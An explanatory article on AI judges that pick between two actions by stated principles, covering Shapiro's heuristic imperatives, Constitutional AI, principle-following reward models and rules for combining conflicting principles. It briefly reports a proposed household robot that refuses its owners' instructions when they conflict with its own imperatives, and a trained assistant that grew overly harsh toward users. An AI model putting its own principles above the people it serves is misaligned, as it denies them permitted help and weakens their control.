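# Discernment models: using an AI judge to choose between two actions by stated principles

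## What a discernment model is and where the idea comes from

A discernment model is a language model that judges which of two actions better fits a set of written principles. Its input is a description of the situation, the two actions and the principles, and its output is a choice with reasons. Developers can use it to produce training material for another model, to steer an AI agent (a system that takes steps in the world as well as answering questions), or to test how a model behaves.

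The arrangement has several parts, and each can go wrong on its own. The *option writer* is the model that produced the two actions. The *principle set* is the text the judge has to apply, which AI companies often call a constitution or a model spec. The *verdict* is the judge's output, which can be the first action, the second action, equal, or undecided. The *explanation* is the text given to support the verdict. The judge works only from someone's description of the situation, and it can choose only between the actions the option writer proposed.

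The term "discernment model" is rare, and most of the relevant evidence comes from closely related systems. These are language models that grade the answers of other models, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and reward models, which score outputs so that another model can learn from the scores. Findings about these systems apply to discernment models only with some care. The merits of an action depend on what happens afterwards, which the judge has to estimate from a few lines of description, whereas it can read an answer in full.

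### The home-care case

A home-care assistant learns that a client has skipped her heart medicine for two days and does not want her daughter to know. Action A is to tell the daughter today. Action B is to keep the confidence and book a nurse's call for tomorrow. The principles are to protect health, respect the client's choices, and keep confidences. The comparison is the same whether the assistant is a person looking for advice or a program choosing its own next step.

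Two of the principles fairly clearly favor B. It is less clear which action better protects the client's health. Action A involves someone else a day earlier, but the daughter may have no more success with her mother than the assistant had, whereas a nurse might succeed. A judge could choose B and explain that the client asked for silence and that a nurse will speak to her within a day. That explanation assumes that one more day without the drug is medically tolerable, and nothing in the situation supports that assumption.

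*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) contains two prompts close to this set-up, although they compare responses rather than actions. With the first prompt, the judge goes through the rules one by one and names the response that follows each rule better. It may answer "None" only where a rule cannot apply to either response, and when uncertain it must pick whichever fits better overall. With the second prompt, the judge reads all the principles at once and replies with a single letter. On the home-care pair, the first prompt might yield A for health and B for the other two principles, while the second would yield one letter, which would not show that the principles conflict. Neither format allows "equal" or an explanation, so a full discernment model needs a longer answer format.

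### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes by computing the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. For the home-care pair, a model might give "A" a probability of 0.62, "B" 0.37, and all other tokens the remaining 0.01. The software running the model then picks a token based on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, it picks the most probable token, so this judge would print A on every run. At temperature one, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the judge would print B in about 37 of 100 runs. The prompts just described ran at temperature zero, which makes verdicts steadier but hides how close the call was. The 0.62 is the probability that the model's next token is "A", not the probability that telling the daughter is right.

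The probabilities come from training. In the usual sequence, which the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes in its textbook, a model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as prompts paired with responses that people wrote, which shifts the model's behaviour towards those examples. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reported that fewer than 100 examples shifted behaviour towards chosen values, and that the effect grew with the size of the model. To make a judge, a developer can put the principles into the prompt of a general-purpose model, fine-tune a model on sample verdicts, or do both.

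Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. Each token of the reasoning becomes part of the input for the next, so the probabilities of "A" and "B" change as the text grows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured this change in agents by forcing an answer at many points during the reasoning, over 1,276 decisions. The mean probability of the action that the agent finally took was 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The agents were not just repeating an action they had already mentioned. On average, the choice was still fairly open when the reasoning began, though a later change of preference could make the decision worse as well as better. These agents were choosing their own actions and had no set of principles to apply. A judge with two options and a short text might settle much sooner.

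*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge that bases its verdict on explicit checks instead of only reading the case. The judge starts from a state *s*₀, which holds the case and any initial context. At each step *t* it performs a check *a*ₜ, such as retrieving a document, and adds the result *o*ₜ to the state for the next step. It gives its verdict when the checking ends at step *T*. In the home-care case, the obvious check is the medication record. Some heart drugs are dangerous to stop abruptly, while others can be safely missed for a few days. A judge that looked up the prescription would not have to guess which kind the client had skipped.

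### Stated principles and predicted preferences

A discernment model judges actions by stated principles, which makes it different from a model that predicts what people like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping chatbots, collects people's choices between pairs of responses and trains a reward model on them. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the method, that human preferences "are what we are trying to model". His *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) told the people making the choices to read two responses and rate on a slider from 1 to 8 which was more helpful, where helpful meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Developers then train the reward model to classify such preferences accurately. Their goal is for the model they go on to train to behave well, but the RLHF Book's lecture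 *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that accurate classification does not guarantee this.

A discernment model's job is to apply the stated principles, so its correct answer can differ from what most people would choose. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 would tell the daughter. A preference predictor should answer A, but a discernment model with the three principles above could correctly answer B. If a fourth principle said that relatives must hear of any serious risk to health, the discernment model's verdict might have to change. The predictor's answer should stay the same, because the 100 people's preferences have not changed.

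In practice, it can be hard to distinguish applying stated principles from reproducing raters' preferences. Words like "respect" and "protect" need interpreting, and a language model learns to interpret them from text that people wrote and often from their ratings too. A judge given the principles might still answer much as the average rater would without them. Nobody would notice on most pairs, because both methods would choose the same action. One way to tell them apart is to edit the principles and check whether the verdict changes.

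There is also a philosophical case for preferring written standards. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tan Zhi Xuan of MIT criticises the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences and argues for systems that learn social norms. In the home-care case, for example, a care worker keeps confidences because the role requires it, whatever the worker, the daughter or a panel of raters would like. But the judge still has to be given the norms in some form, and somebody has to write the principle set, so the question of whose standards count remains.

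### The heuristic imperatives project

The term comes from David Shapiro. The Futurati Podcast's *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?* describes him as a former engineer who became known for his YouTube tutorials. Shapiro proposed that an autonomous AI system should follow three aims: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. He first called them core objective functions.

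An early version of the judge appeared in April 2021 in Raven AGI's *Generating Core Objective Function Training Data*. Shapiro had language models invent situations and propose actions, then had a model rate each action as positive or negative under each aim and explain the rating. This version judged one action at a time, but it already had the main parts of a discernment model. Some explanations were poor justifications for their verdicts. For a situation about 500 million people in chronic pain, the language model GPT-2 proposed killing all of them to reduce suffering. The verdict was rightly negative, but the explanation was that the population would soon recover and suffering would return to its previous level. In another sample, taking an injured dog to the vet was rated negative under the third aim, increasing understanding, because it would make the dog less happy. Shapiro warned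 that these ratings came from a very lightweight model in an early test, so they are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Shapiro next moved away from verdicts. His repository *Core Objective Functions*, published under the account name daveshap, contains a training file and names a fine-tuned model from October 2021. The input is any text followed by one of the three aims. The output covers how the text relates to that aim, possible causes and suggested actions. The documentation gives no accuracy figures. In *Implementing Core Objective Functions*, a forum post that accompanied a video demonstration, Shapiro reported "early success" with the fine-tuning but called the dataset somewhat limited.

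He later dropped the old name as "inaccurate and vague" and switched to "heuristic imperatives", a heuristic being a rule of thumb. One commenter in the forum thread *What is a heuristic imperative?* objected that the new name didn't fix the real problem, which was that nobody had defined suffering or prosperity, and that any politician could endorse both aims and do nothing. The fuller wording in the GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* helps a little. It defines prosperity, for example, as well-being, flourishing and economic growth for all life forms. It also says a system should pursue all three imperatives at once and find a balance, "as humans do with their various needs". This gives a judge little guidance on the home-care pair, because none of the imperatives mentions confidences and the judge still has to find the balance itself.

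The discernment model itself belongs to a project that Shapiro called reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and the project proposed two models to supply the rewards, a yes/no model and a comparator. The comparator corresponds to a judge between two actions. The project also listed a set of cooperating models by role, including a DISCERNER, a MOTIVATOR (which designs actions), an EVALUATOR and a FORECASTER. The plan had contributors work in three phases. They would create training files for the two models, test the models on established prompts, and then use them to label new data and train further models, in a loop that was supposed to improve itself.

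The project published a description of this plan and some teaching videos. The podcast *Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, which reposts Shapiro's material, lists a first episode on synthesising scenarios, and AI Masterclass lists a second on synthesising actions. Both concern the inputs to a judge. The project's description reports no test results for the comparator or the yes/no model.

Shapiro returned to the imperatives in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023), which puts them in the top layer of a six-layer agent and treats them as unranked principles. It recommends that, in the long run, a group of models make the moral judgements, to guard against the biases of any single model. One illustration is a hypothetical household robot that has orders to serve its owners but would politely refuse an instruction that conflicted with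 the imperatives. This example puts the imperatives above the owners' wishes but does not rank the imperatives against each other. According to the paper, nobody had yet implemented the full design.

Critics mostly attacked the imperatives as goals for a powerful AI. In the discussion *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, one reader imagined a world with an all-knowing, prosperous AI and no people, "hence zero suffering". Another called the imperatives "thoroughly insufficient" but thought them good candidates for a written constitution. The first objection is weaker against a model that only compares two actions, because it cannot propose human extinction, only choose it over the alternative. The objection still partly applies, because GPT-2 had proposed a mass killing as a way to reduce suffering, and a judge has to be able to reject such an option for the right reason.

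### Three uses of the judge

One use of a discernment model is to label training data. In Constitutional AI, the best-known method of this kind, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model decide which of two responses was better and trained a preference model on the labels. Shapiro's loop had the same structure. A single wrong label has little effect, but the next model learns a consistent bias in the labels.

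The judge can also choose an agent's next action. Shapiro proposed a weak form of this for his 2021 model, whose output would feed into a chatbot's internal thoughts and push its decisions in a prosocial direction. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) describes a judge that makes the choice itself, although for reasoning problems and without moral principles. A model first simulates the state that each candidate action would lead to. A fine-tuned discriminator then writes out how those states differ before selecting one. The discriminator was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect options from the same question, whereas ethical choices seldom have a known correct answer. The idea of comparing simulated outcomes still transfers, at least in principle. For the home-care pair, where a bad choice would affect the client the same day, the judge would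 compare a state in which the daughter knows and the client may stop confiding in the assistant with one in which a nurse's call is booked and the client is still off her medicine tonight.

Finally, developers can use the judge to evaluate a model. They pose the home-care case to the model under test, note which action it favours, and treat the discernment model's verdict as the reference answer. The developer jormeijer proposed a related scheme in *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework*, which would score answers against Shapiro's three imperatives, with a numerical weight on each criterion. The repository contains a file format and a list of future work, but no scores.

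Published evaluations often give the judge the similar but narrower task of identifying which action a response chose. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the judge reads a model's response next to two actions and returns the number of the action the response recommends, or zero for neither, with a brief explanation. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used judges to label the first action a response commits to, and told them not to "decide which action is better". If a long, hesitant answer ended by booking the nurse, such a judge would return B. It could do this accurately without being able to tell whether B was the right action.

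## How the judge is built and trained

### The feedback model of Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and complete example of a judge that chooses between two options by written principles. The researchers wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful outputs. They still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but a language model, called the feedback model, produced all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness.

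To make each of those labels, an earlier version of the assistant acted as the option writer and produced two responses to a prompt, which was usually meant to provoke harmful behaviour. A program drew one principle at random from a list of 16. Under one of them, the judge had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The program then combined the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), into a multiple-choice question. A few worked examples came before the question, which ended with the words "The answer is:". The feedback model, typically a plain pretrained model, did not have to write out an answer, because the program read off its probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescaled them to add up to one.

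The result is a soft label, such as 63% for A and 37% for B, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. They trained a preference model on the labels, then trained the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scored highly.

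They also tried letting the judge reason first. They used a model already trained to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning, and prompted it to think step by step. On 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, so the probability of that option came out close to 1 however hard the case was. An assistant trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses. To counter this, they clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

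Clamping is a crude fix because it keeps the direction of the judge's verdict but loses most of its strength. If the judge reasons about the home-care pair and ends up 99% in favour of booking the nurse, the clamped label is 60%, the same as for a pair where the judge was only 70% sure. An alternative that takes more compute is to sample the reasoning several times and average the results. If four out of five samples put 98% on booking the nurse and the fifth puts 98% on telling the daughter, the average is about 79% for the nurse, which reflects some doubt. Averaging over five samples improved accuracy on the test comparisons a little further.

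Drawing principles at random was also a form of averaging, but across the dataset. The feedback model judged each pair under only one principle. The preference model then learned from many similar pairs labelled under different principles, and Bai and colleagues found it notably more robust than one trained with a single principle throughout. A discernment model that has to decide one case can't rely on this. If it drew "protect health" for the home-care pair, it might choose A, and if it drew "keep confidences", it would probably choose B. To benefit from averaging, it would have to judge the pair under every principle and combine the answers itself.

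Too much training with this method made the assistant overly harsh towards people who asked for harmful things, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, although the researchers based this on their impression of the outputs and did not measure it.

### From verdict tokens to a preference

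The rescaling step uses only the two verdict tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each:

P(A preferred) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

For the home-care pair, the earlier probabilities of 0.62 for "A" and 0.37 for "B" give 0.62 / 0.99, or about 0.63. Dropping the remaining 0.01 makes little difference here. But if the model had put 0.30 on "A", 0.10 on "B" and 0.60 on other tokens, perhaps because it was about to write "Neither", the formula would still give a 75% preference for A. It therefore helps to check the combined probability of the two letters.

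Judges tend to favour one position, so *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents the two options in both orders. It averages the probability of "A" when an option comes first and the probability of "B" when the same option comes second. If telling the daughter gets 0.62 when listed first and 0.48 when listed second, that option's preference score is 0.55.

Many reward models don't produce a letter at all. They give each option a score, *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a preference. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, write it as

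P(A preferred) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If telling the daughter scores 2.0 and booking the nurse scores 1.5, the gap is 0.5 and the preference for telling her is about 0.62. Scores of 7.0 and 6.5 would give the same preference, because it depends only on the gap. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no fixed zero, so a high score does not show that an action is acceptable.

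In training, the developer starts with the labels and adjusts the model until the formula converts its score gaps into those labels. A soft label of 0.63 corresponds to a gap of about 0.5. A hard label requires a preference of exactly 1, which no finite gap can produce, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A label clamped at 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.41, which may partly explain why clamping made the assistant less extreme.

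Training a judge to predict a letter is closely related to training it to produce a score. The GRAM judge predicts "A" or "B", and its developers trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct letter slightly below 1. They showed that the resulting loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty equal to the smoothing factor times the gap between the model's raw values for the two letters. With their factor of 0.1, the gap that minimises the loss for a single example is about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference. When both designs were trained on the same human preference data, a plain scoring model did better on new examples of the same kind, but a plain letter-predicting model did better on a benchmark from a different source. This result favours predicting letters, because a discernment model will often meet situations unlike its training data,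 but the comparison was preliminary and concerned chat responses.

How reliable the probabilities are depends on the model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's token probabilities with the probabilities it stated when asked how likely A was to be better. The average calibration error was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones. The good calibration in Constitutional AI came from a pretrained model without reasoning, so it may not carry over to a modern assistant.

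Even imperfect probabilities can contain useful information, however. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the judge's most probable verdict with averaging all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges averaged, they also did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. That fits the results from Constitutional AI, where reasoning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer and left little to average.

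### Reward models that read principles

An ordinary reward model learns one standard from its training data, so changing the standard requires collecting new data. In 2025, several groups built reward models that apply principles written in plain language.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that writes its own principles. It reads a question and one or more responses, writes principles suited to the case, then critiques the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10.

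Before building it, they tested whether principles help a judge at all. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test item and scored the responses by them, four times per item, and the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct result. They then compared judges with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with the filtered ones:

| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
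|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat comparisons | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, following exact instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat comparisons | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, following exact instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles helped only the weaker model, and only on one test. Filtered principles helped in every case, by 1.2 to 8.9 points. But the filter used the answer key, so some of the gain may come from principles that happened to favor the right response. Nobody has an answer key for the home-care pair, so a developer could not filter principles for it this way.

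In training, the model was first fine-tuned on its own correct judgements. It then received a reward of +1 when it gave the highest score to the response known to be best, and −1 otherwise. In use, it can judge the same case many times with different principles and add up the scores. If one run gives two responses 7 and 6, and another gives them 5 and 8, the totals are 12 and 14 and the second response wins. One run of the model averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Adding up 32 runs raised the model's average to 71.0, and using a separate model to pick out the sounder runs raised it to 72.8. A single run averaged 67.5 when the model did not write principles.

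These are useful gains, but the training rewards the model for generating principles that lead to the known winner. A discernment model has to apply principles that someone else chose, even when other principles would make the decision easier. On the home-care pair, DeepSeek-GRM might generate the principle that a patient's safety comes first, which is not in the principle set.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to take a principle from the user, a prompt and a list of responses, and to produce reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Four large models ranked the training responses, and a program kept the orderings on which enough of them agreed. The team then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a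 larger penalty for misranking two responses of very different quality than for misranking two similar ones.

On a benchmark built from the other 50 principles, which it had never seen, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 81.9% of pairs, up from 71.3% for the general model it started from. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 82.5%. The comparison is not fully independent, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose agreement produced the answer key. However, two human annotators checked the key, and the benchmark kept only rankings that both accepted.

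Training the model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, instead of reinforcement learning, lowered its accuracy to 62.3%, below that of the untrained model. Removing the principles lowered accuracy to 67.4%, and turning off written reasoning during judging lowered it to 73.9%. The last result seems to conflict with the finding that judges do better without reasoning. This model probably differs because it learned to reason during training, while the other experiments used models not trained for judging.

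Yu and colleagues also varied the wording of the principle, using pairs of a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Accuracy was 82.5% when correctness was the only criterion and 81.6% when the principle ranked correctness above length. It was notably lower when the principle gave the two equal importance. Just listing the goals could work worse than the vague instruction "Good responses are preferred." The three home-care principles are also a plain list of goals, so they may well cause the same problem.

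RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback) reduces each judgement to a yes/no question. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from comments that more than 7,000 people had written on chatbot responses. A language model extracted from the comments both principles, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and whether the response met them. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, a majority of three volunteers agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

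The trained judge sees one response and one principle, and its reward is

*R* = log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No)

Suppose the principle is "keeps the client's confidence". If the judge assigns booking the nurse probabilities of 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", that action's reward is about 1.39. If it assigns telling the daughter 0.10 and 0.90, the reward is about −2.20. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely.

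A 70-billion-parameter version of the judge produces a single token in under a tenth of a second. A 32-billion-parameter version reasons first and takes more than ten seconds. Wang and colleagues compared both with RewardAnything and with a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a judge can recognise the correct response, whereas PrincipleBench tests whether it can apply a stated principle such as clarity or lack of repetition.

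| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, one token | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| RLBFF, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

The RewardAnything paper reported 86.4 on RM-Bench, which becomes 83.1 after correcting how the paper averaged across subjects. Some of RewardAnything's deficit on the other two benchmarks comes from the grading, which required judges that see both responses together to choose correctly in both orders.

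The PrincipleBench column is the most relevant to a discernment model, and the RLBFF judge scored worse there with reasoning than without it. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning models have learned to put correctness first, even when the principle concerns something else. The two versions also started from different base models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. If the hypothesis is right, though, a judge told only to keep confidences might use its reasoning to choose the medically best action instead. The Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5 without reading any principle. Most of the benchmark's principles describe things people like anyway, so a judge can do well on it by predicting preferences. Moral principles that conflict with each other would be a harder test.

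*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A judge scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The starting weights were derived from a model's rankings of responses under the constitution, and the experiments used 89 of the criteria. Developers can change a weight and retrain. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved the trained models' answers in the expected direction, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more harmful.

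### Judging pairs, scoring single options and ranking lists

A judge can compare options in pairs, score each one separately, or rank them all in one list. With *n* options, comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls to the model, scoring takes *n*, and ranking takes one. For ten options, that is 45, 10 and 1 calls respectively. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) measured the difference on 15 items from an engineering task. Pair comparison needed 105 calls and cost $0.47, while a single ranking call cost $0.02 and matched the reference order about equally well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.86.

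A discernment model chooses between only two actions, so scoring each one separately saves little computation over comparing them. Comparing them takes one call to the judge, or two if both orders are tried, and scoring them takes two. The number of calls becomes important only when an agent chooses among many possible actions.

The argument for having a judge compare pairs is that it is more accurate than scoring each response separately. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat responses both ways, using a scale from 0 to 100 for the separate scores. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, because the model used only about 20 different values, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9%. When the judge did express a preference, it agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time by scores and 81.1% by comparison. On pairs where the scores tied but the reference had a preference, direct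 comparison nearly always gave an answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So the model could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally. About 500 of the pairs matched a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one, which makes the overall results look somewhat better than they would on close calls.

However, direct comparison is more vulnerable to irrelevant features than separate scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges favor but that have nothing to do with quality. These flipped about 35% of verdicts from direct comparison and only 9% of verdicts from separate scores. This matters when a language model writes the actions. "Tell the daughter" and "gently and respectfully let the daughter know" are the same act, but the judge might prefer the second because of its wording. Scoring each action separately on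 a coarse scale makes the judge harder to sway, but the two actions may tie, leaving no choice between them.

Yu and colleagues found that their judge was more accurate when trained on ranked lists (81.9%) than when trained on the same lists converted into separate pairs (73.2%). Their benchmark also consists of ranked lists, so this result may partly reflect practice with the test's format.

The formats also differ in how much control they give a developer. A direct comparison always picks one action as better, even if both are unacceptable. Scores can show that both fall below a threshold, and scoring each principle separately shows which one an action fails. RLBFF and the weighted criteria of Gaebler and colleagues offer this control. A discernment model could sensibly combine the formats by comparing the two actions directly and also scoring each on every principle, treating a disagreement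 between the two methods as a sign that the verdict is unreliable. This takes more calls, but the number stays small for two actions and a handful of principles.

### A small moral comparator

Most of these judges were trained on comparisons of chat responses. *Moral_Instruct*, a model by the developer rahkaro, comes closer to a discernment model. It takes a social norm, a situation, the person's goal, and two possible actions, and is meant to pick the more moral action and give a reason. The norm serves as the principle set. The developer fine-tuned Falcon3-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters, on 9,600 examples from Moral Stories, a collection of short crowd-written stories in which one action follows a norm and the other breaks it.

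The model's accuracy at choosing the moral action rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 0.56 to 0.28, where guessing gives 0.25. It also got worse at other moral questions, falling from 0.58 to 0.28 on MMLU's moral scenarios and from 0.45 to 0.22 on its moral disputes. The model seems to have learned the format of Moral Stories rather than a general ability to judge actions.

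The improvement is uncertain because the holdout set had only 50 examples. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.80, or from 33 correct answers to 40, and the margin of error on the final figure is about 11 percentage points either way. The developer also used the holdout results to choose the best of three fine-tuned models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. The other two improved by 0.04 and 0.12.

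Part of the damage may come from the weight decay, which *Moral_Instruct* lists as 9,999. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, and normal values are well below 1. The figure could be a misprint, since a model trained with it would probably not have reached 0.80 on anything. The model page gives no results for the quality of the explanations and advises users to read them carefully.

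A judge that lost general knowledge, such as which heart drugs are dangerous to stop, could apply "keep confidences" correctly and still recommend a wait that endangers the client.

### Prompting a strong model or training a small one

A developer can build a discernment model by prompting a strong general model or training a smaller one. Prompting is usually the better place to start, because a strong model has the background knowledge needed to judge actions, and the developer can edit the principles and see the effect at once. Strong models also seem to depend less on well-chosen principles. In the DeepSeek-GRM test, filtered principles added 8.9 points for Gemma on difficult chat comparisons but only 1.7 for GPT-4o.

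Training a judge makes more sense when it has to produce many verdicts or answer quickly. Produced one at a time, the 182,831 labels of Constitutional AI would take about three weeks at ten seconds each, or about five hours at a tenth of a second each. Much of the time saved comes from skipping the written reasoning, though, and the fast RLBFF judge is a large model. A developer who can see a general model's token probabilities can save a similar amount of time by prompting it for a single letter. Privacy is another reason to train a small judge, since a home-care company may not want to send clients' medical details to an outside provider.

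RewardAnything shows that a small judge can work if it is trained on many different principles with reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data made the judge worse than no training, and *Moral_Instruct*, which used ordinary fine-tuning on a single dataset, lost most of its measured general knowledge. Mixing training formats can also help. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trained small judges to score single responses and added pairs made from the same examples to the training data. This raised their F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, by 2.5 points to 90.4, even though the judges scored only single responses once in use.

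Before relying on a small judge, a developer should test it on principles it wasn't trained on and check that its verdicts change when the principles do. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge has probably learned a fixed set of moral preferences, and the developer would do better to go back to prompting a stronger model.

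## How several principles become one verdict

A list of principles doesn't settle which action to choose when the principles conflict. In the home-care case, suppose that telling the daughter today (action A) would protect the client's health slightly better than booking a nurse's call for tomorrow (action B), but B would better respect the client's choices and confidences.

A judge needs a *composition rule* to turn its judgements on single principles into one verdict. Many principle sets lack one, so a judge that has to pick a winner will follow some unwritten rule. Shapiro, for example, gives three imperatives and leaves the system to balance them. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, argue that AI constitutions usually fail in practice where two values conflict, because a constitution that only lists values "leaves conflict handling implicit".

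### Four composition rules

Under strict dominance, also called the strict Pareto rule, an action wins if it does better on at least one principle and worse on none. Under a priority order, the principles are ranked, and the winner is the action that does better on the highest-ranked principle where the two differ. With weights, each principle gets a share of the total weight, and the action favored by the larger combined share wins. Under a majority rule, the action that does better on more principles wins.

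| Composition rule | Home-care verdict |
|---|---|
| Strict dominance | Undecided |
| Priority order, health first | A, tell the daughter |
| Priority order, confidences first | B, book the nurse |
| Weights of 0.6 for health and 0.2 for each of the others | A |
| Equal weights | B |
| Majority | B |

All six rows use the same facts and the same three principles, so the differences come entirely from the composition rule.

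Each rule has its own weakness. Strict dominance is the safest, but it gives no verdict when principles conflict, which is when people most want help. A priority order with health first requires breaking any confidence for the smallest gain in health. The majority rule's verdict depends on how the author happened to divide the list of principles. "Respect the client's choices" and "keep confidences" overlap here, because the client chose not to let her daughter know. If the author merged them, the vote would be tied one to one. If the author also split health into "prevent harm" and "support recovery", A would win two to one.

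*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system that combines priorities with addition. The user sorts the values into ranked layers. The system adds up each action's effects within the top layer and moves down a layer only if the actions tie. In the paper's example, Hal is a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, the same pattern as telling the daughter.

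If Hal's life is alone in the top layer, the verdict is that he should take the insulin. If both lives share the top layer, they cancel out, and the verdict depends on property, in the layer below, so he should leave it. A minor value can therefore determine a life-and-death verdict when the major ones are balanced. The same happens with the home-care pair. If only health is in the top layer, the verdict is A, but if confidences are there too, the two cancel out and the client's choices make the verdict B.

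Badea counts this flexibility as a strength and suggests using the system to find out which ordering of values produces a desired outcome. That is useful for exploring a dilemma, but it is a hazard in a judge that is supposed to apply stated principles, because anyone who picks the ordering after seeing the two actions can get either verdict.

Using a single principle might avoid the problem. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", or aim for a level of welfare that is good enough. (A prima facie duty is one that a stronger duty can override.) But someone would still have to decide whether the client loses more welfare when her carer breaks a confidence or when she misses another day's medicine, and by how much. That trade-off is harder to see when it is part of measuring welfare. Both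 actions might also be good enough, in which case the duty would give the judge no basis for choosing between them.

### Learning the rule from cases

People often find it easier to agree on a case than on how much weight each principle should get. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) therefore learns a rule for combining duties from cases on which ethicists agree. For each action, the ethicist gives every duty a whole number, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. For each duty, GenEth subtracts the worse action's number from the better action's. The learned rule is a set of clauses, each setting a minimum for some of these differences. One action is preferable to another if its differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

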